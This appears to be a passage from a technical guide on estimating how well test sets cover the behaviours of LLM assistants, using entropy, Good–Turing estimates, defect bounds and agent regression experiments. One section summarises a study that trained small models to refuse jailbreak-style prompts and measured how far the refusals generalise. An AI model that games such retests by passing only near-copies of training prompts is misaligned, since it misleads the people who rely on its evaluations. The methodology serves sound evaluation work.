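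Customers' messages vary in far more ways than a set of templates can. Some are rambling, misspelled or angry, or mention the important fact only in passing. The failure rate from the templates is free of drift but applies only to tidy requests. To find out how much this matters, the shop can also run paraphrases of the same records and check the failures by hand. If the failure rate is 0.5% on the templates and 1% on the checked paraphrases, and the gap is too large to be chance, the paraphrases are harder for the assistant, and testing with templates alone would have missed half of its failures.

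## Behaviours that the sample has missed

An even sample covers only the behaviours on the tester's list. Suppose the shop's tester never thought of disputed charges and split 300 tests equally between order tracking, address changes and returns. The behaviour-weighted rate would be (1% + 2% + 10%) / 3, or 4.3%, instead of 15.75%, and nothing in the results would show that a behaviour was missing.

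### Cluster entropy

*Cluster entropy* measures how evenly tests spread over a set of groups. If pᵢ is the share of tests in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one group has all the tests, and reaches its maximum, ln k, when k groups have equal shares. The 300 tests above have an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10, the highest possible for three groups.

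Sturgeon and colleagues used k-means to sort HumanAgencyBench's 500 tests for each behaviour into 20 topics, then calculated the entropy of the topic shares. It ranged from 2.88 to 2.94, against a maximum of ln 20 = 3.00, which is about the same as for 18 or 19 topics with equal shares. Some of this evenness arises because they had already selected the tests by taking one from each of 500 smaller clusters.

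A high entropy score can't rule out a missing topic, because k-means derives the 20 topics from the tests themselves. If the set had no tests about medical decisions, k-means would still divide the remaining tests into 20 groups, and the entropy could be just as high. A fixed list of 20 topics wouldn't help much either, because a test set that omitted one topic and covered the other 19 equally would score ln 19, which is also 2.94.

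A sample can also miss whole behaviours. Sturgeon and colleagues started with eight behaviours and dropped two (following tedious but harmless instructions, and admitting limitations) because they were hard to test automatically. They disclose the omission, but no measure of evenness over the remaining 3,000 tests would reveal it.

### Comparing the tests with a specification

To find behaviours that the tests missed, the tester needs a list of behaviours that doesn't come from the tests. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) takes its list from the prompt that a language model used to write a piece of software. A program splits the prompt into requirements and asks a model whether a given test follows from them. It then increases the model's attention to one requirement at a time, and counts that requirement as covered if the model becomes more confident that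 the test follows.

In one example, a function must average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if n is greater than m. If a program omits the last rule, two ordinary tests can run every line of it. A tool that checks only which lines ran would then report complete coverage, but the requirement check would flag the rule as untested. On two sets of programming tasks, tests written to cover the requirements exposed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests written to cover the code.

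This method can't flag a requirement that nobody wrote down. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models. The practitioners said they constantly encountered cases that nobody had anticipated, many of which appeared only when colleagues or early users tried the system.

### Good–Turing estimation

A random sample of real prompts gives some evidence about what is still missing. Suppose a tester sorts 500 prompts from users of some assistant and finds 100 behaviours:

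| Times the behaviour appears | Behaviours | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| Three times | 8 | 24 |
| Four times | 5 | 20 |
| Five times | 4 | 20 |
| Six or more | 28 | 366 |

*Good–Turing estimation* uses the behaviours that appear exactly once, known as *singletons*. The chance that the next prompt shows a new behaviour is roughly the number of singletons divided by the number of prompts, which is 40 / 500, or 8%.

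To see why, we can take one prompt out of the sample and check whether its behaviour appears among the other 499. For 40 of the prompts, it doesn't, so a prompt picked at random from the sample has an 8% chance of showing a behaviour that none of the others show. The 501st prompt is in almost the same position, but it has 500 earlier prompts to match instead of 499, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a result that this average excess is at most 1/n for n prompts, or 0.2 percentage points here.

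Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, report that Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details. They also compare several confidence intervals. If N₁ behaviours appear once and N₂ appear twice, an approximate 95% interval is

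N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

In the example, the interval is 8% ± 3.3 points, or about 4.7% to 11.3%. If no behaviour appeared only once or twice, the formula would give an interval of zero width. When there are very few or no such behaviours, Chang and colleagues recommend a different formula, which would give an upper limit of about 0.7% for 500 prompts.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of Good–Turing estimation varies with the population but is never more than about 0.62/n. With 500 prompts, the typical error is therefore at most 3.5 percentage points. No other method can guarantee a typical error below 2.2 points for every population.

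### What the estimate assumes

The prompts must be independent random draws from the population the tester cares about, so an even sample can't provide the estimate. If a tester takes 25 prompts from each of 20 behaviours, no behaviour appears only once, and the formula gives 0% however many behaviours are missing. Adding paraphrases of every prompt has the same effect. The tester should first draw a random sample of users' prompts, identify the behaviours in it, and then build the even sample from those behaviours.

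Several messages from one customer aren't independent either. Suppose 30 of the 40 rare requests came from customers who each sent a second message about the same problem, and the sample included both. Those 30 behaviours would each appear twice, leaving only ten singletons, and the estimate would fall to 2%. Using one message per customer avoids this.

Sorting errors can also make the estimate too high. If a program wrongly assigns each of 15 ordinary prompts its own behaviour, only 25 of the 40 singletons are genuine, and the estimate should be 5%. It is worth having a person check the singletons, since they are only a small part of the sample.

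A figure for missing behaviours also depends on the partition, and means little without it. Splitting behaviours can raise the number of singletons but never lower it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect of finer divisions on recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Dividing the data by activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, with a larger share of the data in thinly covered states each time. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples.

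Pal and colleagues set a minimum number of examples because seeing a state once is rarely enough to judge performance on it. They calculate their reported shares directly from the sample, which gives unseen states no weight, but Good–Turing estimation can include them. The estimated probability of all behaviours seen exactly k times is (k + 1) × Nₖ₊₁ / n. Adding this up for k = 0 to 4 in the example gives

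(40 + 30 + 24 + 20 + 20) / 500 = 26.8%

Only about 8% of use involves behaviours the tester has never seen, but about 27% involves behaviours with fewer than five prompts in the sample.

### Undiscovered defects

Software testers use the same method for faults. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats testing as a search for new species, where a species is a kind of program behaviour. A program called a *fuzzer* generates random inputs and records which species each one produces. If no input has caused an error so far, the first error would be a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input causes an error (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). But the fuzzer's inputs may be nothing like those of real users.

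Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the method to users instead. If people who try a product before release encounter defects n times in total, and s of the defects occur exactly once, the bound is s/n. The tester doesn't need a separate estimate of how people use the product, because the encounters already reflect it.

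The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, s/n averaged 29.3%, and the true chance averaged 27.7%. But s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of individual samples, and in 57% with 50 encounters. A developer who wants a safe upper limit should use the top of a confidence interval instead of s/n.

The estimate also depends on what n counts. Suppose 10,000 conversations with the shop's assistant include 200 failures, and ten kinds of failure occur once. Dividing ten by 200 gives an estimate that about 5% of future failures will be of a new kind. Dividing ten by 10,000 gives an estimate that about 0.1% of future conversations will contain a new kind of failure. Every draw in the simulation above is an encounter with a defect, so its percentages are shares of failures. To forecast how many users will be affected, a developer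 also has to count the users who met no defect.

The method needs a record of every encounter with a defect. A typical bug archive has one entry per defect, no matter how many people encountered it, so every defect looks like a singleton and s/n is 100%. The bound also gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a lost payment, but a tester can avoid this by counting only serious failures.

One defect can hide another. If the shop's assistant can't find an order, it never reaches the step where it would miscalculate the refund. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this doesn't invalidate the bound, because users can't encounter the hidden defect either. However, repairing the first defect exposes the second, so the bound applies only to the version tested.

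### Why the number of missing behaviours is harder to estimate

The missing 8% in the earlier example could consist of 80 behaviours that each account for 0.1% of use, or 8,000 that each account for 0.001%. The next prompt has the same chance of involving a new behaviour in both cases. The number of singletons indicates how much probability is missing, but gives very little information about how many behaviours share it.

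*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers have six meanings, three of which appear once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen answers is 3/15, or 20%. In the population assumed for the example, the true figure is 21%, made up of 21 unseen answers with a probability of 1% each. The close match is partly luck, since the formula from Chang and colleagues gives a standard error of 18 percentage points for such a small sample.

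Two standard methods for estimating the number of unseen answers give 2.3 and 5.8, far below 21. The lower figure comes from Chao's formula, N₁² / (2N₂). *The Rest is Silence* (2025) applies this formula to music and explains that it gives only a minimum. For the 500 prompts, the minimum is 40² / 30, or about 53 missing behaviours, but there could be thousands.

Predicting new behaviours over a short period is easier. A formula by Good and Toulmin, which Vipulanandan and colleagues describe, gives the expected number in t × n further prompts as

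tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …

For another 100 prompts, t is 0.2, so the tester should expect about 7.5 new behaviours. The formula becomes unreliable if the new sample is larger than the original.

The share of failures among the 500 random prompts estimates the use-weighted failure rate without correction, because each missing behaviour had a chance of being drawn in proportion to its use. An estimate from a stratified sample of the 100 known behaviours needs correcting because it leaves the missing behaviours out. Suppose the known behaviours account for 92% of use and fail on 5% of requests. The overall failure rate is then between 4.6% (if the missing behaviours never fail) and 12.6% (if they always do).

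The behaviour-weighted rate has no such useful limits. Suppose the 100 known behaviours have an average failure rate of 10%. If 80 are missing, the rate over all 180 is between 5.6% and 50%. If 8,000 are missing, it is between 0.1% and 98.9%. A tester can report a behaviour-weighted rate for a stated list of behaviours, but can't extend it to everything users might ask.

### Seven known defects in an agent

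Even if every behaviour were listed, an average might not reveal a fault in one of them. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested this by adding seven known defects, one at a time, to an airline's customer-service agent and repeating two of them in a shop's agent.

One test suite had 50 hand-written tasks. For the other, a language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each, 90 in total: an ordinary request, an unusual one, and one that looks suspicious but is harmless. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. The generated suite detected one of the seven airline defects, and the hand-written suite detected none.

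If a defect affects b of the tests that the agent used to pass, in a suite of N tests, it can lower the pass rate by at most b/N. The measured drop can still be larger because of random variation, or because the defect also affects tests that the tester didn't expect it to.

Yadav could trace five of the defects to particular tests. Four of these defects could lower the pass rate by at most ten points in either suite, so their effect on those tests could not exceed the threshold. The table shows some of the airline results in percentage points, with minus signs for improvements.

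| Defect | Suite | Tests touched | Largest possible fall | Fall over all tests | Fall over touched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool removed | Generated | 12 of 90 | 9 | 8 | 67 |
| Cancellation tool removed | Hand-written | 7 of 50 | 6 | −4 | 43 |
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | Generated | 0 of 90 | 0 | 4 | No tests |
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | Hand-written | 13 of 50 | 4 | −6 | −31 |
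| Most of the policy deleted | Generated | 51 of 90 | 49 | 2 | 8 |
| Every customer transferred to a person | Generated | 9 of 90 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

Removing the cancellation tool made the agent fail all three hand-written tasks that it had previously passed using the tool. Even so, total passes rose from 25 to 27, because results on unrelated tasks happened to improve. Looking only at the tasks that needed the tool revealed the damage.

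The deleted 24-hour rule shows that an even grid can miss a behaviour. The grid had three scenarios for each of 30 requirements, but the rule was not one of those requirements. Deleting the rule improved the results on the hand-written suite, because the original agent had been applying it too strictly.

Scoring by requirement didn't help with the agent that transferred every customer. The defect changed many kinds of conversation, and the grid had no category for whether a conversation ended in a transfer. In the shop version, no test in either suite mentioned transfers, but the pass rate on the hand-written tasks still fell by 17 points.

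More variety in the test scenarios helped only when it matched the defect. A suite of 30 airline scenarios with ordinary requests detected none of the seven defects. Yadav also drew 20 mixed suites of the same size, and five detected the transfer defect, probably because unusual requests led to more transfers. Across all seven defects, the mixed suites made only six detections in 140 attempts. Adding customer types had no clear effect, partly because it also changed the number of tests.

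These experiments are small and use one model as agent, simulated customer and judge. When Yadav reran the seven hand-written cancellation tasks three times each, the original agent passed only three of 21 attempts and the damaged agent passed none, which shrank the estimated fall from 43 percentage points to 14. Yadav also knew which requirement to check. Someone checking 30 unaffected requirements with separate 95% intervals should expect one or two false signals, so it is sensible to retest any requirement that shows a suspicious change, using new tests.

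### Searching for different kinds of failure

A program can use the results so far to choose the next tests, instead of having every test planned in advance. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, on chatbots given harmful requests, two navigation assistants and two assistants that control car functions. The program describes each test by features such as the type of restaurant, the user's politeness and any missing words, and a language model turns these features into a request. The program gives priority to tests that produce bad responses and differ from earlier failures, and recombines their features to create new tests.

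To compare how varied each method's failures were, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and clustered them. They then took the same number of failures from each method and counted how many clusters each sample reached. The best guided method reached 78% of the clusters on average, the same as choosing features at random. A search that rewarded failures but not variety reached 72%.

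The guided method usually found more failures than random sampling in the same two hours. With GPT-5 in one of the navigation assistants, it found 116 on average, compared with 56 for random sampling. With GPT-5 in BMW's car-control prototype, however, random sampling found slightly more (32, compared with 28.5).

The equal sample sizes make the comparison of variety fair, but they remove the benefit of finding more failures. The guided method's full set of failures might cover more clusters than the full set from random sampling. Neither percentage measures completeness, because the clusters include only the kinds of failure that at least one method found.

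Some of the failures are also debatable. One group included requests such as "Turn the headlights", which the assistant treated as an instruction to keep them off. Some alterations deleted words, so a missing "on" may have made the request unclear, which would be a case of drift.

The guided search is often better for repairing a system but, like other tests aimed at likely failures, it overstates the failure rate. The number of behaviours it finds only once also doesn't give a valid Good–Turing estimate of the probability of encountering an unseen behaviour.

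### Tests that the developer has trained on

A developer who sees the failed tests can use them to improve the system, which makes those tests less representative of the cases that weren't tested. In the *Evaluation Game* paper described earlier, Wang and colleagues measured how far such an improvement spreads. They gave three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, extra training to refuse 47 prompts designed to get around safety rules. They then tested each model on 2,999 other prompts of this type, collecting ten replies to each.

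All three models refused more often when a prompt's embedding was close to that of one of the 47 training prompts, and the improvement faded with distance. The models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so the training hadn't simply made them refuse everything. Their accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than two points.

A retest that uses prompts similar to the training prompts can therefore understate the failure rate. Suppose that after training, a system fails on 5% of the harmful requests close to its training prompts and on 30% of the others. If the close ones make up a tenth of all harmful requests, the true failure rate is 27.5%, but a retest with light paraphrases of the training prompts would show about 5%.

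The size of this effect in commercial systems is unclear. The three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and the training used few examples and a method that adjusts a small part of the model. Developers of leading models train on many more kinds of examples, which may spread an improvement further. A single other model judged all the replies, and the distances depend on the choice of embedding. The experiment also doesn't show how far a new prompt must be from the old ones to be safely independent of them.

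Changing a system's instructions can cause the same problem without any training. Lee and Kahng recommend a test set that grows as developers find failures and revise the instructions to fix them. Such a set is useful for checking that old failures haven't returned. But the developers choose many of its cases because the system failed on them, then revise the instructions until it passes, so the final pass rate is a poor guide to how the system will handle new requests.

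To estimate the failure rate after an update, the tester needs prompts that the developer hasn't seen. They should come from the same partition and sampling procedure as the old prompts, but shouldn't paraphrase them. Wang and colleagues assume that a developer sees every prompt an outside tester sends, which is realistic when the system runs on the developer's computers. The tester can then use each batch of prompts for only one estimate. A tester with 2,000 prompts could divide them at random into four batches of 500 and use a new batch for each of four updates.

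Running both versions of the system on an old batch of prompts and a fresh one helps separate real improvement from narrow repairs. Suppose the earlier version fails on 12% of both batches, and the updated version fails on 2% of the old prompts and 9% of the fresh ones. The failure rate has fallen by ten points on the old batch but only three on the fresh one. With 500 prompts in each batch, the gap between 2% and 9% is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The fall from 12% to 9% is only about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent, so the update may not have helped with new requests at all.
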